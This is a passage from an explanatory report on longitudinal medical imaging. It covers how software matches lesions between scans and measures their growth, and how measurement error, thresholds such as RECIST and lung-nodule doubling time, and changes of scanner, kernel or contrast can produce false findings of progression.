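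**adjusted features = current × normalised(current − prior) + current**

The first term strengthens features that have changed, and the second keeps the rest of the current scan available. Of 537 patients with two scans, only 74 had new lesions, so the network had 65 patients to train on. Their scans came from ten scanner models, and in a third of cases the FLAIR scan type changed between 2D and 3D.

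On 22 other patients with new lesions, the network had an average Dice score of 0.26 and an F1 score of 0.38. Its F1 score on public MSSEG-2 patients was 0.47, closer to the competition winner's result, although the test patients were different. The researchers warn about comparing Dice scores between papers. One earlier study gave a perfect score to every patient who had no new lesions. Under that rule, LongiSeg's Dice score on the MSSEG-2 patients would have risen from 0.27 to 0.47 without any change to its outlines.

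For a doctor, the more useful question is whether the patient has any new lesions. Hindsholm and colleagues added 58 stable patients to the 22 with new lesions and tested three versions of the network, trained on different data. The versions were right only 34 to 46% of the time when they marked a patient as having new disease activity, and 84 to 91% of the time when they marked a patient as stable. The second figure is high partly because most of these patients were stable, so calling all of them stable would have been right 72.5% of the time. In the original group only 14% had new lesions, so with the same sensitivity and specificity an even larger share of the positive results would be false.

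Many of the failures were in patients with few new lesions, and eight of the 22 had only one. In one false alarm, from an MSSEG-2 patient, the supposedly new lesion already had a faint outline on the earlier scan. The researchers suggest that, until larger datasets exist, segmenting all the lesions on each scan separately and then matching them between scans may be more practical.

### Matching lesions between scans

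Cancer follow-up also requires matching, because a doctor needs to know how each known lesion has changed. In a common approach, registration maps the centre of the old lesion onto the new scan, a segmentation model outlines any objects it finds in a box around that point, and the program treats the object whose centre is closest to the centre of the box as the same lesion.

In *Unstable Prompts, Unreliable Segmentations* (2025), Rocholl, Smit and colleagues tested this approach on 300 CT scans of people with metastatic melanoma (skin cancer that has spread). Radiologists in Tübingen had outlined every lesion on both the baseline and follow-up scans. The researchers used ULS23, a general-purpose lesion segmentation model trained on single scans with the lesion always in the middle of the box. Many of the training images also contained other lesions that nobody had outlined, so the model learned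 to treat anything off-centre as background.

At baseline, the researchers centred each box on the true middle of the lesion. At follow-up, they used the point that registration had carried over. Many of these points were close to the right place, but a fair number were more than 10 mm off. The researchers then sorted the results into four groups:

- a correct match
- a correct blank, where the lesion had disappeared and the model outlined nothing
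- a wrong match, which included outlining something when the lesion had disappeared
- a miss, where the lesion was still there but the model outlined nothing

Wrong matches and misses together made up 26.3% of results at baseline and 31.8% at follow-up, and segmentation quality fell significantly. The rise in errors looks small partly because 31% of follow-up results were correct blanks, which were impossible at baseline. Correct matches fell from about 74% of results to about 37%, although much of that drop reflects successful treatment.

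Registration can't explain all of these errors, because more than a quarter of the results were wrong at baseline, where the model had perfect centres. Rocholl and colleagues also point out that treatment or disease changes the shape and appearance of lesions between scans, which could make them harder to segment even with perfect alignment. However, the follow-up result may be too favourable, because the researchers used the true centre whenever the dataset had no carried-over point.

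To isolate the effect of misalignment, they took the 30 lesions that the model had segmented best and moved the box away from each one in steps of 5 mm, up to 50 mm. Every match was correct with no shift, but fewer than half were correct by 10 mm. Segmentation stayed good up to about 20 mm, after which Dice scores fell close to zero. Beyond 25 mm there were almost no correct matches, and in most cases the model outlined nothing.

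Matching probably failed earlier than segmentation because of the nearest-object rule. A shifted box may still contain a well-outlined lesion, but another object can be closer to its centre. The researchers acknowledge that some of their larger shifts were unrealistic because they could move the box from one organ to another. The result at 10 mm matters more in practice because real registration errors reached that size.

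### From one alignment error to a false verdict

Suppose the patient with bowel cancer has an unchanged 15 mm lesion in her liver, and a deeper breath causes registration to place its centre 25 mm too high. The segmentation model finds nothing there, so the program wrongly records the lesion as resolved. If a separate detector then searches the whole scan, it finds the lesion in its true position. The program has no earlier lesion left to match it with, so it reports the lesion as new. Under RECIST a definite new lesion means progression, so the alignment error could also lead to a false finding of progression.

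If the box is misplaced by only 10 mm, the nearest object might instead be a neighbouring lesion 28 mm across. The program would then report that the 15 mm lesion had grown by 13 mm. The patient's sum of diameters would rise from 60 mm to 73 mm, just past her 72 mm threshold for progression.

Rokuss and colleagues wrote rules against such mistakes into the instructions for their language-model agent. If a lesion isn't near the expected point, or if registration has failed, the agent must search the full height of the body covered by both scans. Before calling a lesion new, it must check the same place on the baseline scan. If the tissue was already visible there, the lesion was missed at baseline and isn't new. Anything attached to a known lesion counts as growth or merging, and the agent marks doubtful cases as equivocal and follows them. It must also give every baseline lesion a status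 at each follow-up, such as present, too small to measure, absent or merged, so that none drops out of the record unnoticed.

### Better ways to match

Some programs match lesions by how much they overlap after registration. *Longitudinal tracking of multiple sclerosis lesions in the spinal cord* (2026) compared five strategies and found that this one worked best. It measures overlap as intersection over union, the volume that two outlines share divided by the total volume they cover. Matching by overlap again works less well for small lesions. In one failure, the baseline lesion was on slice 6 of the scan and the follow-up lesion on slice 7, so a slight misalignment was enough to lose the match. Requiring less overlap would match such pairs but could also link different lesions that lie close together.

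Matching lesions one at a time also can't properly handle lesions that merge or split. *Unbalanced optimal transport for robust longitudinal lesion evolution* (Qahqaie, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that matches all of a patient's lesions at once. It treats the lesions on each scan as piles of material and looks for the way to turn the first set of piles into the second with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for moving material increases with distance relative to lesion size, and also depends on how reliable the registration seems in that area. The program can send one pile to two places to represent a split, or let material appear and vanish to represent new and resolved lesions. It matched lesions more accurately than methods based on distance alone.

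Appearance can also help match lesions between scans when many lie close together. *Towards AI Lesion Tracking in PET/CT Imaging* (2024) describes a program for prostate cancer scans that combines registration with a network trained to compare pairs of lesions. It correctly re-identified 89% of the lesions that were still present.

Another approach is to have a doctor check the lesion's location. The 2025 autoPET IV competition included a task on the Tübingen melanoma scans. Its *Evaluation criteria* show that competitors received the centre of each lesion on the follow-up scan, so the task tested how well programs outlined a lesion whose location they already had. It did not test finding the lesion, the step that had caused so much trouble for ULS23.

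*Promptable Longitudinal Lesion Segmentation in Whole-Body CT* (Kirchhoff, Rokuss and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which had a Dice score of about 0.64 in the team's own tests. Much of the improvement over simpler versions came from first training the network on thousands of artificial scan pairs. Giving the network the earlier image as well as the earlier outline raised the score by less than 0.01 with this training step, and didn't help without it.

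In *Exploiting Longitudinal Context in Clinician-Verified Interactive Lesion Tracking*, Kirchhoff, Rokuss and colleagues (2026) then measured the effect of location by running their model twice on a held-out third of the melanoma patients. The model detected 77.7% of lesions with a Dice score of 0.61 when it used lesion centres from registration, and 95.5% with a Dice score of 0.74 when it used the true centres, which stood in for a doctor's correction. No doctor took part, so the second result is the best case for this kind of checking. The study also doesn't show how long checking would take or how often a hurried reader would accept a wrong point.

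The gain was much smaller on a second set of scans, from 45 people with pancreatic cancer, where using the true lesion centres raised the Dice score only from 0.58 to 0.60. The model had detected 93.7% of those lesions without this help, and their blurred edges made them hard to outline even when their location was known.

The team also trained the model on imperfect centres to address the flaw that Rocholl and colleagues had found in ULS23. Half of the training points came from registration, and some lay outside the lesion. In a test on an earlier version of the model, training without such points reduced the Dice score from 0.54 to 0.46.

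A program can find and outline the right lesion and still be wrong about whether the disease has progressed. A study presented in a *Research Presentation Session* on cancer imaging at a European Society of Radiology meeting tested a program that followed 391 target lesions in 238 patients from baseline to follow-up. The median Dice score was 0.80, and the program's sum of diameters was typically off by 3.2 mm, but it misjudged progression in 21% of patients.

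## Measuring growth and deciding whether it is real

A sum of diameters can cross the cutoff for progression without any real growth. A change counts as real only if it is larger than measurement error would normally produce.

### From size to progression

Radiologists usually measure a lesion's diameter with on-screen callipers. Software can instead add up the voxels inside the lesion's outline to get its volume. For a sphere of diameter d, the volume is:

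**V = πd³/6**

A lesion's volume changes proportionally more than its diameter. When a sphere doubles in volume, its diameter grows by only 26%, because the cube root of 2 is about 1.26. The 20% rise in diameter that RECIST requires for progression is a 73% rise in volume if the lesion grows equally in every direction. But some malignant nodules grow mainly along the length of the body, which a diameter on a horizontal slice doesn't capture (Snoeckx, Silva and colleagues, *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT*, 2025).

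According to *An Innovative Approach to Target Lesion Progression*, RECIST's other condition, a rise of at least 5 mm, keeps progression from being declared too early in patients with little tumour to measure. If the smallest sum of diameters so far was 15 mm, a 20% rise would be only 3 mm, which measurement error could easily produce. A 20% rise equals 5 mm when the smallest sum is 25 mm, so the 5 mm condition is the stricter one only below that.

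Radiologists who agree on the sum of lesion measurements at baseline can still disagree later about progression. *RECIST 1.1 assessments variability* describes two radiologists who measured the same two lesions differently. Their differences cancelled out in the baseline sum but not at follow-up, when they disagreed about progression.

### The smallest detectable change

If someone measures an unchanged lesion many times, the results scatter around an average. The standard deviation of that scatter is the standard error of measurement, σ. Calculating a change takes two measurements, each with its own error. When the errors are independent, their variances add up to 2σ², so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × σ. On a bell curve, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, which gives:

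**smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ**

Lung researchers call the same quantity the repeatability coefficient. Prokop and colleagues assume it is 1.5 mm for diameters measured by hand when the same person measures both scans, and 15% for software volumes of well-outlined nodules. Under these assumptions, volumes are much more precise. The diameter of a 6 mm nodule calculated from its volume is within about 0.2 mm of the true value, compared with 0.6 mm for the average of three hand measurements at right angles.

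Measured changes in 5% of stable lesions still fall outside the 95% limit, and half of these lesions appear to have grown. A change that exceeds the limit is probably real but may be too small to matter to the patient.

### Measuring change directly

The factor of √2 applies when the two errors are independent, as they roughly are when software outlines each scan separately. If the errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference becomes σ × √(2(1 − ρ)). A correlation of 0.96 reduces it to a fifth of what it would be if the errors were independent. Software that compares the two scans directly, as SIENA does at the brain's edge, can measure change with less error because many of its mistakes affect both scans alike and cancel out.

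In *Reliable measurements of brain atrophy in individual patients with multiple sclerosis*, Smeets, Ribbens and colleagues (2016) measured the benefit. The team included staff of the Belgian company icometrix and had developed MSmetrix, a program that registers two brain scans in both directions and averages the volume changes it calculates from the Jacobian determinants. Ten people with multiple sclerosis had two scans on the same day on each of up to three scanners. After removing four pairs with flawed images, the researchers had 23 pairs in which the true change was zero. They compared MSmetrix with SIENA, and both with versions that measure each scan separately:

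| Method | Median error in brain volume change | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| MSmetrix, direct | 0.13% | 0.7% |
| SIENA, direct | 0.17% | 1.2% |
| MSmetrix, two separate volumes | 0.62% | 3.8% |
| SIENAX, two separate volumes | 0.82% | 6.8% |

People with multiple sclerosis lose about 0.5 to 1.3% of their brain volume a year, and healthy people lose 0.1 to 0.4%. A typical error from subtracting two separately measured volumes could therefore hide a year's loss or create the appearance of one. The two direct methods did not differ significantly.

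The medians make the direct methods look slightly better than they are. If the errors followed a bell curve, a median of 0.13% would imply a smallest detectable change of about 0.4%, but one of only 23 pairs was off by 0.7%. The researchers suggest treating a loss as potentially abnormal only if it exceeds about 0.7 to 1% a year. Many patients with ordinary disease-related shrinkage would fall below that cutoff.

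MSmetrix and SIENA were also tested on scans of three healthy people, each scanned 40 times on one machine within a month. For successive scans up to three days apart, the median error was 0.19% for MSmetrix and 0.31% for SIENA. These figures include normal daily variation in the brain as well as measurement error.

The gain can be smaller elsewhere in the body. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis Systems for Lung Cancer* cites a study of 50 lung nodules in which registering the scans and matching each nodule's shape reduced the variance of the measured volume change from 11.54% to 9.35%.

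### The same brain on three scanners

Changing the scanner makes separate measurements much less reliable. For *Reliability of brain atrophy measurements in multiple sclerosis using MRI*, van Nederpelt, Amiri and colleagues (2023) scanned 21 people with multiple sclerosis twice on each of three machines from different manufacturers. All the scans took place within about a week, and the patients got up and walked a few steps between the two scans on each machine. Six free programs then measured brain volume on every scan separately. The smallest detectable changes for the whole brain were:

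| Program | Same scanner | Different scanners |
|---|---|---|
| SAMSEG | 1.02% | 5.73% |
| SynthSeg | 1.26% | 5.48% |
| FastSurfer | 1.43% | 12.17% |
| FreeSurfer | 1.56% | 5.43% |
| CAT12 | 2.55% | 7.62% |
| FSL | 3.67% | 5.77% |

FastSurfer was among the more repeatable programs on a single scanner but by far the least repeatable between scanners. Each scanner used its own protocol, so the between-scanner figures also include the effect of different settings.

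The researchers estimate that follow-up could reveal a patient's brain loss in one to two years if the scanner stays the same, but would take five to ten years if it changes. The shorter estimate applies only to the better programs. If a patient loses 0.5% a year, the loss would exceed SAMSEG's limit after about two years and FSL's after more than seven.

The intraclass correlation, a common measure of reliability, can hide this problem because it measures how well a test distinguishes one person from another. It was above 0.9 for whole-brain volume on the same scanner, which the researchers rated as excellent. But people's brains differ so much in size that even a rough measurement can distinguish them, and detecting a 1% change in one person is much harder.

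### A nodule that measures 25% larger

Lung screening programmes often convert a change in volume into a volume doubling time, the time a nodule would take to double at its measured growth rate:

**doubling time = Δt × ln 2 / ln(V₂/V₁)**

Δt is the time between the scans, and V₁ and V₂ are the two volumes. The formula assumes exponential growth, which most lung tumours show. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* gives results from NELSON, a Dutch and Belgian screening trial, for growing nodules of 100 to 300 mm³. The chance of cancer was 9.9% for doubling times of 400 days or less, 4% for 400 to 600 days, and 0.8% for more than 600 days. About nine in ten of the fastest-growing nodules were not cancer, since benign nodules can grow too.

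Suppose software measures a solid nodule at 113 mm³, the volume of a 6 mm sphere, and finds it 25% larger after 90 days. Its diameter has grown by only about 0.46 mm, but its volume doubling time is about 280 days (90 × ln 2 / ln 1.25). This is close to the median of 248 days for malignant solid nodules in a Korean study that Prokop and colleagues cite, so the nodule appears to be growing at a dangerous rate.

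A radiologist with callipers could not confirm this. In research that Snoeckx and colleagues cite, the 95% limits for repeat measurements of a nodule's diameter were ±1.4 mm for the same reader and ±1.7 mm between readers. Both figures are at least three times the change in this nodule's diameter.

Software is more precise, but estimates of its precision vary widely. The 25% rule in British guidelines and the NELSON trial came from older same-day studies, mostly of metastases. In *Defining growth in small pulmonary nodules using volumetry*, Bartlett, Kemp and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 100 small nodules that were not known metastases. Each of the 41 patients was scanned twice within 13 minutes on the same machine. For 95% of the nodules, the difference in volume between the two scans should lie between −16.4% and +14.6%. A second reader got identical volumes for 95 of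 the 100 nodules, so most of the variation came from the scans, not the person using the software.

QIBA's *Small Lung Nodule Volume Assessment and Monitoring in Low Dose CT Screening* (2023) is a standard from the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance. It puts the smallest detectable change at 80.3% for a 6 mm nodule and 38.8% for a 10 mm one, assuming the same scanner, software and radiologist both times. The nodule's apparent growth would therefore mean different things under different rules:

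| Rule or study | Change that counts as growth | Result for a 25% rise in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | More than about 15% | Possibly real growth |
| Australian screening programme | More than 25%, with a doubling time under 600 days | On the borderline |
| European recommendation, at three months | Doubling time under 250 days, or a rise of about 28% | No substantial growth |
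| QIBA | More than 80.3% | Within measurement error |
| Lung-RADS, the main US guideline | More than 1.5 mm in diameter within a year, or a rise of about 95% | No growth |

Much of the disagreement arises because the figures cover different conditions. Bartlett and colleagues' 15% figure came from one scanner, which is partly why the Australian programme rejected it, and they also left out nodules that the software outlined poorly. QIBA allows for a wide range of scanner models, bases its figures partly on simulations and expert opinion, and expects much smaller errors from advanced equipment. In an older same-day study that Snoeckx and colleagues describe, the 95% limits were about ±12% for completely outlined nodules and ±30% for incompletely outlined ones. A 25% rise is therefore good evidence of growth if the outlines are complete and both scans come from the same modern machine, and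 weak evidence otherwise. Reliability also depends on nodule size. *Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment* found that measurements of 3 mm nodules varied widely whatever the reconstruction settings, while those of 5 mm nodules were repeatable on thin slices.

Lung-RADS also has a volume threshold for growth, an increase of more than 2 mm³. That is less than 2% of the volume of a 6 mm nodule, far below any estimate of measurement error, whereas a 1.5 mm increase in the same nodule's diameter would add about 108 mm³. The threshold may have come from the volume of a sphere 1.5 mm across, which is about 2 mm³.

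### Why the doubling-time cutoff changes

The doubling time of 280 days also looks more precise than it is. With a smallest detectable change of 15%, the true ratio between the two volumes could plausibly be from 1.06 to 1.44, which gives a doubling time between about 170 and 1,030 days. If the measured rise had been only 10%, the range would have included no growth, and the doubling time would have had no upper limit.

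A longer interval helps because the nodule has more time to grow while the measurement error stays the same. If this nodule kept doubling every 280 days, its volume after a year would be about 2.5 times the original. With the same 15% error, the estimated doubling time would be between about 240 and 340 days.

Under the European recommendation, a nodule therefore goes to a diagnostic workup if its doubling time is under 250 days at three months, 400 days at six months or 500 days at a year. These cutoffs correspond to volume increases of roughly 28%, 37% and 66%. Prokop and colleagues explain that the aim is to find nodules that truly double in less than 600 days without sending many slower ones to workup. An earlier European statement used 600 days throughout, but at three months that corresponds to a rise of only 11%, which is within measurement error even for good software. In practice,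 a 6 mm nodule with no suspicious features would have its first follow-up at six months, so a three-month result like this one would be less common.

The two papers that set out the recommendation differ on nodules that first appear during screening. Snoeckx and colleagues list growth of more than 15% at the three-month check as a reason for workup, while Prokop and colleagues use the 250-day doubling time. A new nodule that grew by 25% would go to workup under the first rule and return to yearly scans under the second.

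### How many alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate program can produce many false alarms when progression is uncommon. Suppose 1,000 patients have follow-up scans and 100 of them have truly progressed. A program with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of those 100, and with 90% specificity it wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so half of its alarms are false. If only 10 patients had progressed, there would be 9 true alarms and 99 false ones.

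Cancer is even rarer among the smallest nodules found in screening. In the US National Lung Screening Trial, doctors confirmed cancer in 12 of 3,822 nodules that measured 4 to 6 mm at baseline. If a program checked these nodules for cancer with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 97% of its alarms would be false.

Repeated scans increase the risk of a false alarm. If a stable patient has a 5% chance of one at each scan, the chance of having none in ten scans is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of such patients would have at least one. Having several lesions raises the risk in the same way. If each of ten stable nodules has a 2.5% chance of seeming to grow, there is a 22% chance that at least one will do so on a single follow-up scan.

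These calculations assume that the errors are independent, which they often are not. A nodule attached to a blood vessel may be hard to outline every time, so false alarms may recur in the same few patients. And if the baseline measurement is too small, every later scan will seem to show growth.

RECIST is especially prone to this last problem because it compares each new sum with the smallest so far, and the smallest of several measurements is likely to be too low. Suppose a patient's tumours total 60 mm at every scan, and the standard error of measurement is 2 mm. The smallest of the first five sums will on average be about 2.3 mm too low, so the sixth scan will on average show about 2.3 mm of false growth.

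### What a stricter threshold costs

If the smallest detectable change is 15% and errors follow a bell curve, a 15% threshold would wrongly flag about 25 of every 1,000 stable nodules as growing, while a 25% threshold would flag fewer than one. But the higher threshold would detect only 26% of nodules that had truly grown by 20%, down from 74%. In practice, it would also flag more stable nodules than this calculation predicts, because large errors are more common than in a bell curve. One nodule in the study by Bartlett and colleagues differed by 32.8% between two scans taken minutes apart.

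Bartlett and colleagues modelled how much delay the 25% rule could cause. They assumed that a rise of 15 to 24% in three months was real growth and that doctors should investigate once a nodule reached 200 mm³. Under the guidelines they examined, a 130 mm³ nodule growing at this rate would count as stable and have its next scan at 12 months. It would reach 200 mm³ between 6 and 12 months, so the investigation could come up to six months late. Nodules of 80 mm³ or less would still be under 200 mm³ at the 12-month scan, so the rule would cause no delay.

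Early stability is weak evidence that a nodule is harmless. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* cites a screening study in which only 7% of 76 cancers had grown measurably after three months. The Australian programme chose a doubling-time cutoff of 600 days rather than a stricter 400 partly because some of its participants wait two years for their next scan. To catch slow growth, the European recommendation also has a team of specialists decide what to do if a nodule's diameter has increased by 5 mm since baseline, however long that took.

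### Using every scan

When a patient has three or more scans, software can fit a growth curve through all of them. Each additional scan makes the estimated doubling time more precise and reduces the influence of a single bad measurement.

Another approach, change-point detection, looks for the date when a series of measurements shifts to a new level. For each possible date, the program compares how closely the measurements fit a single average for the whole series with how closely they fit separate averages before and after that date. If the separate averages fit better by more than a set threshold, the program reports a change.

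Suppose a brain tumour measures 10.0, 10.3, 9.9, 10.1, 11.2, 11.3 and 11.2 ml on seven successive scans. If the smallest detectable change is 15%, comparing any two scans cannot establish growth, because the largest rise is only 14%. The series as a whole still shows a clear shift after the fourth scan. The squared distances from the average add up to 2.39 if all seven scans share one average, but only 0.09 if the first four and the last three have separate averages.

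Fathallah-Shaykh, DeAtkine and colleagues (2019) applied a version of this method to slow-growing brain tumours in *Diagnosing growth in low-grade gliomas with and without longitudinal volume measurements*. Their program detects shifts in the root-mean-square level, a type of average that gives large values more weight. It requires at least two scans between change points, which makes one odd measurement less likely to count as a new level. The method runs "online", using only the scans available by each visit. An offline version analyses the complete series, including scans a doctor would not yet have had.

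The method needs a fairly long series of scans, and the study included only patients with at least four. The researchers based the detection threshold on the median tumour size in their own patients, so it may not suit other hospitals. *Diagnosing growth in low-grade gliomas with and without artificial intelligence-measured longitudinal volume* (Fathallah-Shaykh, Sotoudeh and colleagues, 2026) found that poor tumour outlines can cause false alarms when no doctor reviews the AI's work. A new scanner could also cause a false alarm, because it can shift every later measurement while the tumour stays the same.

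## Changes of scanner, protocol and software between scans

A smallest detectable change measured on one scanner is valid only while the scanner, its settings and the software stay the same. Hospitals change all three, and a single change can shift a measurement by more than several years of disease would.

### A scanner upgrade in Basel

In 2016 the University Hospital Basel upgraded its MRI scanner from a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla to 3 tesla. *Brain atrophy measurement over a MRI scanner change in multiple sclerosis* (Sinnecker, Schädelin and colleagues, 2022) compared scans of 26 healthy people and 20 people with multiple sclerosis taken before and after the upgrade, about three and a half months apart, using SIENA, which measures how far the brain's edge has moved. The healthy people appeared to have lost 3.4% of their brain volume (standard deviation 0.6 percentage points), and the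 patients 4.1% (standard deviation 0.8 points).

Real loss is much slower, roughly 1% a year in people with multiple sclerosis. The *MAGNIMS consensus recommendations on the use of brain and spinal cord atrophy* mention a proposed cutoff of 0.4% a year for abnormal loss. The healthy volunteers in Basel, whose average age was 31, seemed to lose more in a few months than most patients lose in three years. Software that converts changes into yearly rates would have shown the patients' brains shrinking by 14% a year.

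Healthy brains barely change in three months, so the researchers treated the 3.4% as the effect of the upgrade and added it back to each patient's result. The patients' average loss fell to 0.7%, and the scanner no longer had a significant effect in their statistical model. Even the average may not be fully corrected, because a patient who loses 1% a year should lose about 0.3% in three and a half months, not 0.7%. The gap could be chance, since the estimated difference between patients and healthy people ranged from 0.28 to 1.20 points. But the upgrade may also have affected the patients' measurements differently, since they were 24 years older on average. Age made no significant difference among the healthy volunteers, but most of them were young.

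The correction helps much less with an individual patient, because adding the same number to every result leaves the results just as spread out as before. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 95% of patients' results fall within about 1.6 points of the average, a range far wider than the change the disease causes in a year. If the healthy group's results followed a bell curve, about a quarter of them would still appear after the correction to have lost more than 0.4%, the proposed limit for a whole year. Some of the spread is ordinary measurement error and daily variation in the brain's water content, but nobody can tell how much of it applies to a given person.

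Sinnecker and colleagues say the correction is suitable only for groups, and only for their own upgrade. They could not check it by scanning people on both machines in the same week because the hospital had already removed the old one.

The team also tried three ways of correcting the images, but none improved the measurements. Bias-field correction evens out gradual changes in brightness across the image. Histogram matching rescales the brightness of one scan so that its overall mix of light and dark resembles the other's. Lesion filling replaces the brightness of multiple sclerosis lesions with that of normal tissue.

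### What a different magnet does to the picture

An MRI scanner uses radio pulses to knock hydrogen nuclei out of line with its magnetic field, then records the signal they give off. How quickly the nuclei realign depends on the tissue, and they take longer in a stronger field. The timing of the pulses determines how these differences appear as light and dark in the image. In Basel, the field strength, the pulse timing and the coil that receives the signal all changed, which altered the contrast between grey matter, white matter and fluid.

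This matters most at the brain's edge, where many voxels contain some brain and some fluid. Software uses their brightness to locate the edge, so a change in contrast can move it. In a brain of the size used earlier to explain SIENA, an inward shift of 0.23 mm is enough to produce an apparent loss of 3.4%. The voxels in Basel were about 1 mm wide, so that shift is about a quarter of a voxel. Histogram matching may have failed because it applies one brightness rule to the whole image, which can't correct for two tissues that look alike on one scanner but different on another.

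Scanners also differ in how they distort the picture. To locate a signal, the machine adds a magnetic field that should rise steadily from one side of the head to the other. In practice the rise is uneven, which stretches some parts of the image and squeezes others. Vrenken, Jenkinson and colleagues (2012), in *Recommendations to improve imaging and analysis of brain lesion load and atrophy*, warn that uncorrected distortion can substantially affect measured atrophy. Correcting it requires another round of interpolation, which adds blur, but for SIENA the benefit seems to outweigh the blur. Unevenness in the main field can also displace or weaken the signal, although this rarely matters on ordinary brain scans.

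Vrenken and colleagues add that newer coils and very strong magnets have made gradual brightness variation more common and more severe. Both Basel scanners had built-in corrections for this and for distortion, so the change in contrast is a more likely cause than either.

### Two magnets on the same day

Lysandropoulos, Absil and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying brain volumes for Multiple Sclerosis patients follow‐up in clinical practice*, removed the passage of time from the comparison. They scanned 18 people with multiple sclerosis on a 1.5 tesla and a 3 tesla machine on the same day, twice on each. They then measured the "change" with SIENA and MSmetrix:

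| Program | Two scans at 1.5 tesla | Two scans at 3 tesla | One scan at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIENA | 0.07% | 0.10% | 2.99% |
| MSmetrix | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.35% |

These are median errors, ignoring direction. The same-scanner errors are unrealistically low because the patients stayed in the machine between scans. The researchers, some of whom worked for the company that makes MSmetrix, think the software performed better because it uses the whole brain rather than only the edge, where contrast matters most. But its remaining errors went in both directions, so subtracting the average error would hardly reduce them.

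SIENA's errors in this study mostly made brains look larger at 3 tesla, whereas brains looked smaller at 3 tesla in Basel. Applying the Basel correction to these patients would have turned a false gain of 3% into one of more than 6%. *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners for total brain volume measurements*, a study from Saudi Arabia, found an average difference of only 0.6% between the two field strengths. The scanner models, settings and software all differed between the studies, so a doctor cannot correct for a change from 1.5 to 3 tesla with a single standard figure.

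Brain measurements can differ between scanners even when the field strength stays the same. In the Taiwanese study *Regional brain aging signatures predict mortality through neurovascular immune mechanisms*, researchers upgraded one 3 tesla Siemens scanner to another and changed a single timing setting. Measurements differed systematically between the 253 people rescanned on the old machine and the 191 rescanned on the new one.

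Mismatched scans are common in ordinary care. *Real-world brain volumetry in multiple sclerosis* (Temmerman, Vanremoortel and colleagues, 2025) reports on pairs of routine scans from 162 Belgian patients, taken four to five years apart. Only 72 pairs were usable. In 16 of the rejected pairs, the patient had received contrast agent for one scan but not the other, and about 50 pairs were too dissimilar on an automatic image-similarity index. The researchers would have preferred a stricter similarity limit for judging individuals, but it would have excluded too many people.

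The 72 remaining patients lost 0.17% of brain volume a year, compared with 0.29% in healthy volunteers scanned on a single research machine. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is odd for a disease that speeds up brain loss. Leftover scanner effects are one possible reason.

### Slice thickness and sharpness in CT

CT brightness has a standard scale, but the image also depends on how the computer reconstructs it. Each voxel shows the average density of the tissue inside it. In slices 2.5 mm thick, a 6 mm nodule covers only two or three slices, and the voxels at its top and bottom mix nodule with air. The reconstruction kernel can smooth the image, which blurs the nodule's edge, or sharpen it, which makes the edge clearer but adds grain. Software that outlines a nodule by counting voxels above a certain density will therefore get a different volume when the slice thickness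 or kernel changes.

*Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment* (2026) measured these effects with 15 artificial nodules in a model chest. The nodules were 3 to 12 mm across and had three different densities. The researchers tested 13 reconstruction settings, scanning the model four times for each and moving it slightly between scans. The true volumes never changed, so the errors for solid nodules show what a change of kernel alone would do:

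| Slice thickness | Error with smooth kernel | Error with sharp kernel | False growth when switching from smooth to sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 mm | −2.9% | 0.0% | 3% |
| 1.25 mm | −2.5% | +0.5% | 3% |
| 2.5 mm | −7.1% | +5.9% | 14% |

Changing the kernel between scans has little effect on measurements of solid nodules when slices are thin, but with thick slices it adds about 14% false growth, close to the 15% that Bartlett and colleagues treat as the limit of measurement error. If the same shift occurred in patients, on top of ordinary error, about 45% of stable nodules would exceed a 15% threshold and about 7% would exceed a 25% threshold. Bartlett and colleagues suggest returning to the 25% threshold when the settings differ between scans.

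Nodule size and kernel had the largest effects on the average error, while slice thickness mainly affected how much repeated measurements varied. Subsolid nodules, which are hazy and only slightly denser than the lung around them, were much harder to measure. For the faintest type, halving the width of the area shown in the image changed the average error from −14% to +110% when a sharp kernel was used. The smaller pixels were noisier, and the sharp kernel amplified the noise until the software could no longer find the edge.

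Subsolid nodules of 3 mm were unmeasurable with every setting, and the software sometimes failed to outline them. For solid nodules of that size, errors stayed below 20%. Real nodules are probably harder to measure, because the artificial ones were smooth spheres that did not move with breathing. The researchers had also tuned the software on the same scans.

Reconstruction can affect what a program identifies as a nodule as well as how large the nodule appears. In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* (2025), Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues ran a commercial AI program on different reconstructions of the same 300 screening scans from Tianjin, China. The program had to identify scans with a solid or partly solid nodule large enough to affect follow-up. It found 77.5% of these scans when they were reconstructed with a medium-soft kernel, but only 31.5%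 with a sharp one.

The program still detected 82% of the important nodules on the sharp images, close to the 87% on the softer ones. But it usually misjudged their type on the sharp images, agreeing with the radiologists on 18% of the nodules compared, down from 88% on the softer images. In one case it labelled a solid nodule as calcified, a type that did not count towards follow-up. Changing from 1 mm to 2 mm slices made little difference. The study used only one visit per person, but if a hospital switched from the sharp kernel to the softer one between visits, the program could add an old nodule to the list of important findings as if it were new.

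### Contrast agent and radiation dose

For many CTs, staff inject an iodine-based contrast agent that makes blood vessels and tissue with a rich blood supply look brighter. It also makes lung nodules measure larger. In the largest study cited in *The Effects of Iodine Attenuation on Pulmonary Nodule Volumetry*, 101 nodules measured almost 10% smaller on average without contrast. Three smaller studies found differences of 3 to 8%. These comparisons needed two separate scans, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between scans. The paper's own experiment avoided this problem by using a scanner that can produce several versions of one scan, with the iodine more or less visible. A nodule's measured volume increased with its brightness.

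In liver scans, the timing of the scan after injection matters as much as the contrast agent itself. Metastases from bowel cancer usually show up best about 70 seconds after the injection, when the healthy liver around them is brightest. Suppose one of the invented patient's scans starts too early, before her liver has brightened, and a small metastasis blends into it. If her next scan is timed correctly, the metastasis stands out, and a reader may report it as a new lesion.

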